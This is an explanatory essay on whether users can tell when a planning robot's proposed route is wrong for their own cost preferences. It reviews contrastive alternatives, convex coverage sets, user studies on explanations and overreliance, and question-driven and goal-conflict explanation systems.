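With only two objectives, the robot's prices can't distort the choice of alternative in this way, because once the planner sets a target for one objective, it has only the other to compare. The alternative can still mislead. In another invented case, the only plans are (10,0), (9,5) and (0,6), where the numbers are scores on the first and second objectives and lower is better. The robot prices the first objective at $1 per unit and the second at $2, so the plans cost $10, $19 and $12, and it proposes (10,0). The user prices both at $1 per unit, so for them the plans cost $10, $14 and $6.

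The planner requires an improvement of at least 1 on the first objective, and both alternatives qualify. It then gives the first objective almost no weight, so it compares 5 with 6 on the second objective and returns (9,5). The user sees a $14 plan next to the $10 plan and accepts the proposal, although (0,6) would have cost them only $6.

This goes wrong because the price on the first objective is very low. At the usual price of $1, the planner would have chosen (0,6), at $12, over (9,5), at $19. Many other users would make the same mistake. The plan (9,5) is better than the proposal only for users who would accept more than 5 units of the second objective to remove one unit of the first, while (0,6) is better for anyone who would accept more than 0.6. Users whose rate falls between 0.6 and 5 would reject (9,5), the alternative they are shown, even though they would have preferred (0,6)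 to the proposal.

The plan (9,5) is Pareto-optimal, and some users can see by comparing it with the proposal that the proposal is wrong for them, but it isn't the cheapest plan at any prices. Any user who puts a high enough price on the first objective to prefer (9,5) to (10,0) would save far more with (0,6).

A larger step would fix this case, since a target of 5 on the first objective rules out (9,5). But larger steps can also skip good plans. Suppose the alternatives to (10,0) are (8,1) and (0,12), and the robot's prices are $1 and $3, so it still proposes (10,0). A strict target of 5 leaves only (0,12), which costs the user $12, so the user keeps the $10 plan. With a target of 9, the planner would have shown (8,1), which costs the user $9.

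### What the user can safely conclude

If an alternative has a lower cost under the user's own preferences, the proposed plan isn't best for that user. This holds however the robot picked the alternative, as long as the alternative exists and the robot's figures for both plans are right. The user doesn't have to trust the robot's search or know how the robot weighs costs.

If none of the alternatives fits the user's cost preferences better than the robot's plan, a better route may still exist. The user can't estimate the odds of that because the robot didn't pick its alternatives at random. Participants who saw alternatives chosen this way judged plans more accurately than those who didn't, so the method often picks useful ones, but a user can't tell from the explanation whether it has done so this time.

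A statement that an objective is already at its best possible value is more informative, because it covers every plan. In the building with Route D, the user learns that no route has fewer than 0.2 expected collisions or fewer than 4 private areas. Every route then costs them at least $90 plus the cost of its travel time, so any route cheaper than Route A must be faster, and the user need only consider faster routes. If all three objectives are at their best possible values, Route A is optimal at any prices, and the user can accept it without calculating anything. To rely on these conclusions, the user has to trust the robot's search or have a certificate that a separate program has checked.

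### Better alternatives and their costs

The planner could try several step sizes for each objective, such as targets of 280, 240 and 200 seconds. With targets of 9 and 5, it would have found both (0,6) and (8,1) in the cases above. Each extra target requires solving another hard constrained problem and may give the user another alternative to evaluate. The planner would still not find Route D, however many time targets it tried.

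A planner can also calculate a set of plans that includes a best one for every possible price list. Roijers and colleagues call this a convex coverage set. They describe a public transport system that has to weigh delays against pollution when the price of pollution credits changes every day. Calculating a new plan each day may take too long, so the operator calculates the set in advance and picks the cheapest plan in it when the day's price is known. A user could likewise price each route in such a set, and if none was cheaper than Route A, Route A would be optimal for them.

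This kind of set can be smaller than the full list of Pareto-optimal plans. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the convex set for users whose preferences are a weighted sum of the objectives. In the first two-objective case, the convex set contains (10,0) and (0,6) but not (9,5). Finding the convex set still takes more computing than finding a single plan, and in a large building the list might be too long for anyone to read. According to *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining such sets, users typically choose from them by comparing the objective values, and current methods don't explain which patterns of behaviour produce those values.

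To check one plan, the user needs only part of the convex set. With two objectives, a planner can give the user a complete check by showing the nearest plan on each side when the set is ordered from the highest value on the first objective to the lowest. Each step along this order lowers the first objective and raises the second, and the trade-off gets worse with every step. (If a step offered a better trade-off than the one before it, the plan between them would not be best under any weighting of the two objectives and would not be in the set.) So if the next step isn't worth it to the user, no later step is, and the same argument works in the other direction.

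With three objectives, a plan can have more neighbours than that. In the three-route building, Routes B and D are both neighbours of Route A, and both are faster. A method that shows one alternative for each objective can show only one of them.

The planner can also collect plans by sampling weights. Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2022) run a planner repeatedly with different weights and group the resulting plans by behaviour in *Explaining Quality Attribute Tradeoffs in Automated Planning for Self-Adaptive Systems*. Every plan found this way is best at some weights, so (9,5) would never appear. Evenly spread weights would return (0,6) in about five out of eight runs. But sampling can miss a plan that is best only within a narrow range of weights.

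Wohlrab and colleagues recommend at least 200 samples. Someone who knows the system has to select the variables for the analysis, and the results are statistical plots, which the researchers plan to make easier for non-experts. The groups give a designer an overview of how weights affect behaviour. They are less useful to a person with one parcel, who can't determine from a group's average cost whether a particular route in it has a lower cost than Route A.

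The most direct remedy is to use the user's prices. If the planner looked for a faster route at those prices, it would count $215 of collisions and private areas for Route B and $120 for Route D, and would show Route D. But a planner that has the user's prices doesn't need to look for alternatives. It can search again with those prices and no target, which should be easier than finding even one alternative under a cap and would find the user's best route directly.

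The hard part is finding the weights, meaning how much each cost matters to a person. Roijers and colleagues argue that weighing hypothetical tradeoffs can be much harder for people than choosing between actual options, which is why decision analysts usually present the options first. Nilsson's (2023) master's thesis, *A quality-focused explainability approach for robot mission planning*, presents a tool that combines the two. Users set the weights, see the best path for those weights on a map, and read a text that compares it with other paths. In a study, participants thought aloud while using the tool and rated how much its features helped with the mathematics, time pressure and complexity of the task. Nilsson concludes that the tool eased these difficulties, complexity most of all. Such ratings show how hard the task felt, but people can find a tool easy to use and still set weights that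 don't match what they want.

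## An experiment on judging a robot's route

Researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether people judge a plan correctly. Many studies of robot explanations collect opinions instead, but someone can give an explanation the highest rating and still approve a route that isn't best for their own cost preferences. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020), researchers asked people how well they understood different explanations of a robot's plan, how much they trusted them and which they preferred. *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback* (2020) describes an online study in which 88 participants also gave subjective ratings.

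An earlier study, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), did ask people whether a route was optimal. It used a mock rescue in which a robot plans routes through a damaged building while a commander outside has an outdated map. In the first experiment, 22 students took the robot's place and tried to convince a teammate that a route was optimal by correcting the teammate's map. Most of the 12 students who could mark as much as they liked marked every difference between the maps. The other 10 were told to be brief, and most marked only the differences that made the route optimal on the corrected map. Students were surer that such corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written notes. In a second experiment, a game, participants saw the robot's routes and had to decide whether each was optimal or merely good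 enough.

In that rescue, the robot and the commander disagree about the map, and correcting the map resolves the disagreement. A delivery robot can share a perfect map with its user and still propose the wrong route because it weighs privacy differently than the user does. Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether people can detect this second kind of disagreement. They assigned every participant a cost profile so that the researchers could calculate the right answer to each question.

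### The task

Each participant imagined sending a robot to deliver a package in an office building. The robot proposed a route and gave its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The participant decided whether this was the best available route at the assigned prices, such as $1 per second, then rated their confidence from 0 (not confident at all) to 4 (completely confident). Participants could not see the robot's own prices.

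The experiment had 48 questions, which paired each of 16 cost profiles with three buildings. All the buildings had the same locations and connections, but the researchers placed the obstacles and the public, semi-private and private areas at random in each. In 24 questions, the proposed route was optimal for the participant's costs. In the other 24, it was optimal for a different set of costs, drawn at random for the robot, but not for the participant's.

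The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. Both groups received the same questions in the same order, and each participant answered three of them with a single cost profile. The control group saw the proposed route on the map and its three values. The treatment group also saw one to three alternative routes, each better than the proposal on a particular objective, and the robot's reason for rejecting each alternative.

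### Who took part

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 participants from the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All of them had completed more than 50,000 tasks, had an approval rating above 97% and had passed a test on applying a cost profile to a plan.

There were two more checks during the experiment. Participants had to state the total cost of each proposed route, using a calculator if they wanted. They also answered an easy extra question, in which the proposed route was either the only feasible route that nothing dominated or a very poor one. The researchers excluded seven people who failed these checks. That left 49 in the control group and 50 in the treatment group, with 297 answers between them. (Garlan's slides give the two group sizes the other way round, which makes no practical difference.)

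This screening left only people who could work out roughly what the robot's route would cost them, so mistakes in that calculation are unlikely to explain most of the wrong answers. People had difficulty knowing what the other routes would cost.

### How often participants were right

Some people are better at this task than others, and some buildings are harder than others. Sukkerd and colleagues allowed for both with a mixed-effects logistic regression, whose fitted equation is

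ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.75 + 1.34E − 1.01M + person + question

Here p is the probability of a correct answer. E is 1 for participants who saw explanations and 0 for the others. M is 1 if the case was misaligned and 0 if it was aligned. The last two terms are random effects with mean zero that adjust for differences between participants and between questions.

The paper gives these coefficients but no percentages of correct answers. You can calculate percentages for a typical participant on a typical question by setting both random effects to zero. For a misaligned case without explanations, the right-hand side is 0.75 − 1.01 = −0.26, so p = 1 / (1 + e^0.26), or about 44%. The same arithmetic gives the other three percentages.

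| Group | Case | Right-hand side | Correct | Accepted the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | Aligned | 0.75 | 68% | 68% |
| No explanations | Misaligned | −0.26 | 44% | 56% |
| Explanations | Aligned | 2.09 | 89% | 89% |
| Explanations | Misaligned | 1.08 | 75% | 25% |

Without explanations, a typical participant judged 56% of the routes correctly, while someone who accepted every route would have scored 50%. The typical participant also accepted more than half of the misaligned plans. The participants were experienced workers who had just calculated the route's cost correctly, but the calculation hardly helped them.

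Participants did much better with explanations. Overall accuracy rose to 82%, though the typical participant still accepted a quarter of the misaligned plans.

These estimates come from a fairly small experiment. The 95% interval for the first, 68%, runs from about 55% to 78%. The 44% is too uncertain to show that people without explanations did worse than a coin toss on misaligned plans. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. If the control group's true figure for misaligned plans is 44%, the paper's interval for the effect of explanations implies 61% to 85% for the treatment group.

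Accuracy also varied between people and between buildings. The random effects for questions have a variance of 0.29, or a standard deviation of about 0.54. A typical participant with explanations would be right 63% of the time on a misaligned question one standard deviation harder than average, and 83% of the time on one that is one standard deviation easier. Averaging over all this variation brings every figure in the table slightly closer to 50%, and the four accuracies become roughly 67%, 44%, 87% and 73%.

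### What "3.8 times" means

Sukkerd and colleagues write in their discussion that users who received explanations were "3.8 times more likely to be correct". This can't be literally true, because 3.8 times 68% is 258%.

The figure of 3.8 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. On aligned plans, the odds were about 2.1 to 1 without explanations and 8.1 to 1 with them. The probability of being right rose from 68% to 89%, which is only 1.3 times as high. On misaligned plans, it rose from 44% to 75%, or 1.7 times as high. The paper's results section correctly calls the figure an odds ratio and gives a 95% interval of 2.03 to 7.12. The interval is wide, but even its lower end is a doubling of the odds.

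The odds of a correct answer were 0.36 times as high (interval 0.19 to 0.70) when the plan was misaligned as when it was aligned, a drop of 64%. For the typical participant, the probability of a correct answer fell from 68% to 44% without explanations and from 89% to 75% with them. The paper's discussion describes users as "0.36 times less likely" to be correct in misaligned cases, which sounds like a drop of only about a third.

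### The lean towards "yes"

Participants wrongly accepted misaligned plans more often than they rejected aligned ones, with or without explanations. Without explanations, the typical participant accepted 56% of misaligned plans and rejected 32% of aligned ones. With explanations, the typical participant accepted 25% of misaligned plans and rejected 11% of aligned ones.

Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the willingness to say "yes". Imagine that every route gives the participant an impression of how good it is. Impressions of aligned routes form one bell curve and impressions of misaligned routes form another, and the two overlap. The participant accepts any route whose impression is above some threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, is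 called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of aligned plans accepted) − z(share of misaligned plans accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Without explanations, d′ is 0.47 − 0.16, or about 0.3, so the curves almost coincide. With explanations, it is 1.23 + 0.66, or about 1.9, and the curves are mostly separate.

The threshold is nearly the same in both groups, about 0.3 standard deviations from the halfway point between the curves, on the side that produces more acceptances. At the halfway point, both errors would be equally common. A participant who told the cases apart as well as the treatment group did, but whose threshold was at the halfway point, would make each error about 17% of the time. They would accept fewer misaligned plans and reject more aligned ones than the treatment group did.

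This stability comes partly from the regression, which has no term that lets explanations help more in one kind of case than in the other. In its estimates, explanations raise the odds of a correct answer by the same factor in both, so the lean can't change much. Sukkerd and colleagues tested such a term and left it out because it wasn't statistically significant. But with about 75 answers in each of the four combinations of group and case, the term would have needed to be roughly as large as the effect of misalignment to reach significance. Explanations may therefore have reduced or increased the lean without the experiment detecting it.

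Evidence that participants tended to agree with the robot is stronger in the control group, which received no explanation. Garlan compares that group's answers with the correct ones on a slide headed "Potential Overtrust When Unexplained" and reports this tendency, which he calls bad news when the robot is misaligned with the user.

Participants may have leaned toward "yes" because they trusted the robot. But even a careful participant with no particular trust in it might try two or three detours on the map, find nothing better and answer "yes". A better route is easy to miss in a search like that. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

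### Confidence

Explanations also made people more confident. Average confidence was 2.83 out of 4 without explanations and 0.42 points higher with them (95% interval 0.09 to 0.74). Sukkerd and colleagues call this a medium-sized effect.

Participants were much more likely to be wrong about a misaligned plan, but they were almost as confident. Their average confidence was only 0.01 lower, and a drop of more than about 0.2 would be hard to reconcile with the data. The regression also attributes none of the variation in confidence to the question, although some questions were clearly harder than others. Differences between people accounted for more than half of the variation that the group and the type of case did not explain, so confidence seems to have depended mostly on the participant and very little on the route.

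The researchers also combined correctness and confidence in a score from −4 to 4. The score was the confidence rating for a correct answer and minus that rating for a wrong one, so the most confident mistakes scored lowest. Explanations raised the average score by 1.72 points (95% interval 1.03 to 2.42), and misalignment lowered it by 1.10 (0.38 to 1.81).

These averages give a rough indication of whether people were more confident when they were right. With half the cases misaligned, the control group's average score works out at 0.86 − 0.55 = 0.31. If its members had been equally confident in their right and wrong answers, you would expect about 2.83 × (0.557 − 0.443) = 0.32. If they had been a full point more confident when right, the average would have been about 0.8. For the treatment group, the average was 2.03, and equal confidence predicts 2.07. So confidence appears to have told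 people almost nothing about whether a particular answer was correct, with or without explanations. (This is an estimate from published averages. A proper test would need the individual answers.)

In the treatment group, the typical participant was wrong about 18% of the time, and probably felt just as sure when wrong as when right. It would therefore be risky for a company to have users approve a route when they feel sure and ask for help when they don't.

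### Which part of the explanation helped

The treatment group saw other routes on the map, the differences in travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, and the robot's statement that the improvement was "not worth" the deterioration. No group saw the numbers without the statement, or the reverse, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped.

Most of the benefit probably came from the numbers, since participants could weigh them by their own preferences. The verdict, which reflects the robot's preferences, may even have done harm in misaligned cases by encouraging people to accept a judgement they should have checked. Testing a third group that saw the alternatives and their numbers, but not the verdict, would settle this. Seeing other routes might also have led people to spend longer on each question, and the paper doesn't report how long they took.

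A participant who correctly calculated the cost of every alternative shown, and rejected the proposal only if one had a lower cost, would never reject an aligned plan, because no lower-cost route exists. The typical treatment participant rejected 11% of aligned plans, so those rejections must have another cause, such as a mistake in calculating an alternative's cost or a suspicion that the robot had left out a better route.

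In misaligned cases, the same strategy fails whenever the robot leaves out every cheaper route, as it did with Route D. Sukkerd and colleagues don't report how many of the 24 misaligned questions included a cheaper route among the alternatives. If 18 did, a participant who made no mistakes would score 75% on misaligned cases, the same as the typical participant. The errors would then come from the choice of alternatives, and training users to calculate more carefully would not remove them. If all 24 did, the errors would be the participants' own. With this number, designers could tell whether to work on the choice of alternatives or on helping users avoid mistakes.

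The researchers treat accuracy as a proxy for understanding the robot's reasoning. It is a weak proxy, since someone can correctly reject a plan without knowing the robot's prices. *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (Garlan and Schmerl, 2020), an early project report, makes the narrower claim that explanations helped users determine whether the robot's decisions matched their preferences. The data support this claim more directly.

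### How far the result carries

Half of the plans in the experiment were misaligned, and the rate could be very different in a real building. If it were one in ten, and people answered as the typical participants did, they would be right 65% of the time without explanations and 88% with them. Someone who accepted every plan would be right 90% of the time. Out of 100 plans, a user with explanations would catch seven or eight of the ten bad ones but would also reject about ten of the 90 good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the user loses by following a bad plan, compared with the trouble of looking for a replacement. People might also become less suspicious of a robot that is usually right, and so catch fewer of the bad plans.

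The scoring counts every mistake equally, whether the accepted route costs $1 or $100 more than the best one. Because the researchers drew the robot's prices at random in misaligned cases, the extra cost to the participant presumably varied a lot from question to question, but the paper doesn't report it. Participants accepted 25% of misaligned plans when they had explanations, which would matter much less if they mostly missed small cost differences than if they missed large ones too. Average money lost per decision would be a useful second measure, and the researchers already had the prices to calculate it.

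Every building also had the same layout, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger buildings or tasks other than navigation. With more junctions, a user would have more routes to consider, while the robot would still show at most three alternatives. The random placement of obstacles and private areas added some variety, and the effect of explanations held across 48 questions. But each question received only about six answers, three from each group, which is too few to show which kinds of building make routes harder to judge.

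The participants probably judged routes more accurately than most users of a delivery robot would. They had passed a test on cost profiles, and the researchers had removed those who couldn't give a sensible total. They were also given their prices in dollars, whereas a real user would first have to decide what price to put on a collision or a walk past someone's desk. The benefit of explanations for everyday users is harder to predict. People who struggle with the arithmetic might gain less from extra numbers, or might gain more from seeing a better route drawn on the map.

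There doesn't seem to be a published replication. *Spotlight on Lablet Research #37*, a summary of the same group's project on the security-research site SoS-VO, describes one other study with people. Its 14 participants thought aloud while agreeing on weights for a system's objectives, but the study didn't test whether they could recognise an optimal plan. Garlan's slides from November 2021 outline a follow-up to the robot experiment in which participants could point to a route of their own and ask the robot why it didn't choose it. They would then answer the same two questions about the best option and their confidence. The slides contain no results.

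## What happens when users can question the planner

Garlan's follow-up, in which people could ask the robot about routes they proposed, doesn't appear to have been published. Other researchers have built systems that answer such questions and tested them with people.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes the process as a loop. The user looks at a plan and asks "why this rather than that?" A program turns the alternative into a constraint and adds it to the planning problem. The planner solves the new problem, and the user compares the new plan with the old one. The user can then accept one of the plans or ask another question, keeping or dropping the earlier constraint.

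### What people ask

To find out which questions to support, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people animations of three plans: a family crossing a river, packages travelling by truck and aeroplane, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote down 168 questions, and 157 of them asked "why" rather than "how" or "what". For the second and third animations, the researchers had told participants to ask only about decisions in the plan. They set no such limit for the first, and 65 of the 67 questions about it also asked "why".

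Seven patterns covered 151 of the questions.

| Question | Times asked |
|---|---|
| Why does the plan include this action, rather than leave it out? | 75 |
| Why does it use this action here, rather than that one? | 35 |
| Why doesn't it include this action? | 17 |
| Why does this action come before (or after) that one, rather than the other way round? | 10 |
| Why does this action happen outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 |
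| Why does this action happen at this time, rather than earlier or later? | 6 |
| Why doesn't this action happen within a certain period? | 2 |

In half of these questions, users object to an action without suggesting a replacement, and they name one in only about a quarter. When someone questions Route A, the planner uses its own costs rather than theirs to decide whatever they leave unspecified.

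### How a question becomes a constraint

In Krarup and colleagues' warehouse example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to get two pallets to the right shelves. In the original plan, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry delivers both pallets. This takes 20.003 units of time, the shortest possible. Early in the plan, Tom visits the shelf holding the second pallet, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't load it.

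The program rewrites the planning problem to answer the question. It adds a new fact, "Tom has loaded the second pallet", which is false at the start. It changes the loading action so that it makes this fact true, and adds the fact to the goals. Every plan that reaches the goals must now include the action. The new problem is in the same format, so an ordinary planner can solve it. The new plan takes 23.502 units. Tom has to go back for the pallet after preparing the other shelf, and Jerry can't deliver the first pallet until Tom is out of the way. If the user had asked why the plan includes some action, the program would have forbidden that action instead.

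A plan can satisfy a constraint without testing the user's idea. When the question is why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the planner sends Tom to prepare it but otherwise keeps much the same plan, without using that shelf. Something similar could happen with Route D, the fast route with more collisions that the robot left out of its alternatives. Suppose Route D goes through a cluttered storeroom, and the user asks why the robot doesn't go through there. If Route A plus a short trip into the storeroom and back costs less than Route D, which costs $680 at the robot's prices, the planner will return Route A with that detour. The user will see that this is worse than Route A alone and may wrongly reject all routes through the storeroom.

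### What the second plan can show

A user's question adds a constraint, which rules out some plans and creates no new ones. If the original plan is optimal under the planner's costs, no question can lead to a better plan under those costs. If a question does lead to one, the planner's first search missed it.

Krarup and colleagues automatically generated questions about plans for standard test problems and turned them into 840 constrained problems. On the harder problems, many of the constraints led to better plans, including one that took a third less time than the original. This can happen because their planner doesn't guarantee optimal plans, and a constraint can keep it from spending time on unpromising options. So a user can sometimes discover that a better plan exists by asking a question, without needing an optimality certificate.

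The planner found no plan in time for 86 of the 840 problems. In those cases, users can't tell whether their suggestion is impossible or just hard to plan.

A new plan can also cost more under the planner's cost preferences but less under the user's, which would show that the original plan is misaligned. Whether the user sees such a plan depends on how they ask. If our user asks "why not a faster route?", the planner still chooses by its own cost preferences, so it will return Route B again instead of Route D.

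Now suppose the user asks for a route that is as fast as Route B but crosses no more private areas than Route A. Of the three routes, only Route D meets both conditions, so the planner has to return it whatever its prices are. The user works out that it costs them $360, compared with $390 for Route A, and rejects Route A. (The seven patterns are about actions and their timing, so a system would need an extra question type for this.)

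Each condition that the user adds leaves the planner less room to apply its own prices. A vague question is therefore a weak test.

### Satisfaction with the answers

Krarup and colleagues tested their system on 20 volunteers. The volunteers imagined working in the warehouse and asked questions until they were satisfied with their understanding of the plan or no longer found the system useful. All of them could see each new plan next to the original. For ten of them, the system also highlighted the costs and the differences between the plans. These ten asked an average of 5.1 questions, while the others averaged 3.7.

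Afterwards, the volunteers rated how satisfying the explanations were on a five-point scale. The median rating was 4 with highlighting and 3 without. The researchers report a p-value of about 0.0000001 for this difference. With the t-value they give and only 20 people, it should be about 0.00003. They probably counted each questionnaire answer separately, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

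This experiment compared two ways of presenting an answer. All the volunteers could ask questions, so it doesn't show how much asking helps. It also doesn't show whether people can recognise a bad plan, because everyone started from the optimal 20.003-unit plan and nobody had to decide whether it was optimal.

People can see how two plans differ and still not know why one costs more. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues asked people why one plan was worse than another. Of the 265 reasons people gave, 48 had no effect on the difference. But a user who only wants to know which plan to accept can compare the total costs.

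### Goals that can't all be met

Sometimes no plan can achieve every goal a planner is given. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match have to happen in the evening, so the parent can't do both. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the system replies that they would have to cancel the match.

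The system works this out from two kinds of sets:

- A minimal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can meet together, although dropping any one of them would make the rest possible. The only one here is {cooking, match}. All three goals together are also impossible, but they aren't a minimal conflict, because dropping the shopping doesn't help.
- A minimal correction is a set of goals that the parent could drop to make all the others possible, where dropping only some of the set wouldn't be enough. Here there are two, {cooking} and {match}.

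Every correction must include at least one goal from each conflict. Suppose the shopping also clashed with the match. The conflicts would be {cooking, match} and {shopping, match}, and the parent could drop either the match or both of the other goals. The correction {cooking, shopping} is still minimal, even though it is larger than {match}, because dropping only one of its goals would leave a clash.

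A conflict applies to every plan, so if {cooking, match} is a conflict, no plan includes both. A single alternative plan is less informative. If a user asks for a plan with some feature and the new plan has a drawback, other plans with that feature may not have the drawback. Eifler (2025), in *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning*, raises this as a disadvantage of Krarup and colleagues' method. However, finding conflicts takes a lot of computation, since their number can grow exponentially with the number of goals.

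With a complete list of conflicts or corrections, the parent can prove that a plan is optimal. Fouilhé and colleagues suppose that the match is worth 3 points to the parent, cooking 2 and shopping 1, for a total of 6. Every plan has to leave out cooking or the match, which loses at least 2 points, so no plan is worth more than 4. Shopping and the match are worth exactly 4, so they are the best choice. When there are many conflicts, the parent can add up the points lost under each minimal correction and choose the one that loses the fewest.

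The planner doesn't need to know the parent's points for this. The same list works for any parent, however they value the goals, as long as the program that produced it is correct. But the list only covers goals that a plan either meets or doesn't. Someone who wants a delivery robot to be as fast as possible would have to set a goal such as "arrive within 240 seconds", and they might not know which number to choose.

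### Whether explanations lead to better plans

Eifler tested conflict explanations on crowdworkers with three planning tasks: delivering packages with limited fuel, organising a parent's afternoon and scheduling the work of a Mars rover. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points. Participants chose which goals to insist on, and the system either produced a plan or reported that there wasn't one. They could then try different goals. They earned £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 based on their best score.

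In each task, some participants could also ask why a plan didn't meet a particular goal, and the system listed the goals that conflicted with it. Each task had 50 people with explanations and 50 without, except the parent's afternoon task, which had 70 with explanations. Many people took part in more than one task.

In all three tasks, average scores were higher with explanations. The difference was statistically significant throughout in the parent's afternoon task and after 15 minutes in the delivery task. In the rover task, it was never significant and had almost disappeared by 30 minutes (p = 0.88). Eifler presents the differences as curves over time, with p-values but no effect sizes.

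Some of the advantage may come from how Eifler selected participants. Eifler excluded people who had access to explanations but never asked a question, and had no similar way to identify unmotivated people in the other group. Over the three tasks, Eifler excluded 31 of the 139 people recruited to the group with explanations and only 5 of the 92 recruited to the group without. The people who remained in the explanation group were probably more motivated on average than those in the other group.

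Participants rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness, but those who received them weren't significantly more confident that they knew which goals could be achieved together. In the delivery-robot experiment, explanations did make people more confident.

People were also less likely to ask questions when the system had found a plan. They asked at least one question in 51% to 53% of these cases, depending on the task, compared with 57% to 71% when no plan existed. A person checking a robot's route always has a plan in front of them, usually one that looks reasonable, so they may not think to question it.

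### Menus and conversations

The system that Fouilhé and colleagues tested lets people use their own words to ask about conflicts. A language model translates each question into a form that a conflict-finding program can answer, then translates the answer back. In a pilot study, people without planning experience often struggled to formulate questions. They used the explanations less than the researchers had intended and asked only a narrow range of questions. The researchers therefore added buttons with suggested questions.

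In the main study, 131 crowdworkers had 15 minutes to plan a family's day with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts. One group of 65 chose questions from a fixed menu and received template-based answers. The other 66 used the language model, and about 62% of their questions came from suggestions.

| | Menu and templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average best score (out of 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
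| Reached the maximum score | 9 | 10 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The average scores differ by 0.3 points in favour of the language model, or about 0.07 standard deviations. The published figures imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 points in favour of the menu to 1.8 points in favour of the language model, so the study doesn't show that either system leads to better plans. But people who used the language model rated their system significantly higher for helping them improve their plans and making the task easier.

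Both groups had explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped. Among people who used the language model, those who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33). This could be because the questions were useful or because more determined people both asked more and scored better. There was no such link in the menu group.

One of the most popular suggestions was to ask whether any more goals could be added while keeping the current ones. This is a good way to improve a plan, but a "no" doesn't mean the plan is optimal. Suppose the parent has chosen shopping and cooking, worth 3 points. No other goal can be added, but shopping and the match would be worth 4. The answer only shows whether the parent can gain something without giving anything up. A planner with the wrong cost preferences would usually pass this test, because its plans are Pareto-optimal.

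The best plan in the main study required such a sacrifice. It left out the parent's drink with friends, which was worth 3 points, the most any goal was worth. In Eifler's study, a common strategy was to start with the most valuable goals. Anyone who did that in the main study and then only looked for goals to add could easily have missed the best plan.

### Finding a good plan and recognising the best one

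In both Eifler's study and the one by Fouilhé and colleagues, the researchers told participants the highest score they could achieve. Participants therefore didn't need explanations to know that a better plan existed when they had 24 points out of 27, or that they could stop when they had 27. A person checking Route A isn't told the lowest possible cost. If the robot could tell them that their cheapest route costs $360, they would know that a $390 route wasn't the best.

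Even with this help, only 19 of the 131 participants in the 2026 study found the best plan. The other 112 could tell that their final plan wasn't the best, but ran out of time to find a better one. The delivery-robot experiment instead asked participants to decide whether a better route existed, without having to find it.

Without the maximum score, some people might have stopped too early, and others might have kept looking after they had found the best plan. Neither study shows how common these mistakes would be, but in the 2026 study, the average participant ended up 6 or 7 points below the maximum.

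### Asking and being shown

There doesn't seem to be an experiment that uses the same plans to test whether people are better at telling if a plan is optimal for them when they ask questions or when they see alternatives chosen by the planner. If the planner chooses the alternatives, it can leave out the one that matters to the user, but relying on questions is little help to someone who doesn't ask any or asks the wrong ones.

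Questioning the planner works best when the user's main concern is also the reason the plan is wrong. Our user gives privacy more weight than the robot does, so they are likely to ask why Route A crosses private areas. If the building has a detour that avoids all of those areas and costs the user $370, the planner may find that detour once it has to avoid them.

In the building with Route D, the same question doesn't help, because no route crosses fewer private areas than Route A. Route A is the wrong choice there because the robot gives too much weight to collisions. To discover this, the user would have to ask about collisions, which they have little reason to think of because collisions don't worry them much.

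Seeing an alternative first could help users find the right question. Route B has a higher cost than Route A under the user's preferences, but it shows them that the robot can make the delivery in 240 seconds. They might then ask whether it could do so without crossing more private areas, which would lead them to Route D. A system could therefore show one alternative for each objective and then let users add their own conditions. Researchers could test this by showing the alternatives to two groups, letting only one group ask questions, and comparing how many misaligned plans each group accepts.

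## Why people accept plans they should reject

In the delivery-robot experiment, the typical participant accepted 56% of misaligned plans without explanations and 25% with them. Researchers call it overreliance when a person accepts an AI's wrong answer. One possible cause is effort, since accepting the robot's route spares people the work of looking for a better one. Another is agreement bias, a tendency to say a proposal is right whether or not it is. If people are saving effort, designers should make plans easier to check. That may not be enough if people are biased toward agreeing, and designers may have to ask a different question.

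### What a check is worth

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice. Someone who gets an answer from an AI can rely on it, check it, or solve the task alone. People weigh the time and mental effort of each option against what they expect to gain from it, mostly without noticing. If so, we would expect them to check more often when checking is easy or when a right answer is worth a lot.

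The same reasoning applies to a delivery route. Suppose one in ten of the robot's plans is misaligned, and each misaligned plan wastes $20, as Route A does when the building has a $370 detour. A check that caught every misaligned plan would save the user $2 per plan on average. If the user values their time at $30 an hour, $2 is worth four minutes of checking. Someone with one parcel to send might reasonably skip a longer check. If the robot will repeat the route 250 times, the same check would save $500 on average, which is worth more than 16 hours of the user's time.

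Accepting a bad plan isn't always bad judgement. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcome and by the strategy behind it. In its example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%. If the person is unsure, accepting the AI's answer is the right strategy, even if that answer turns out to be wrong.

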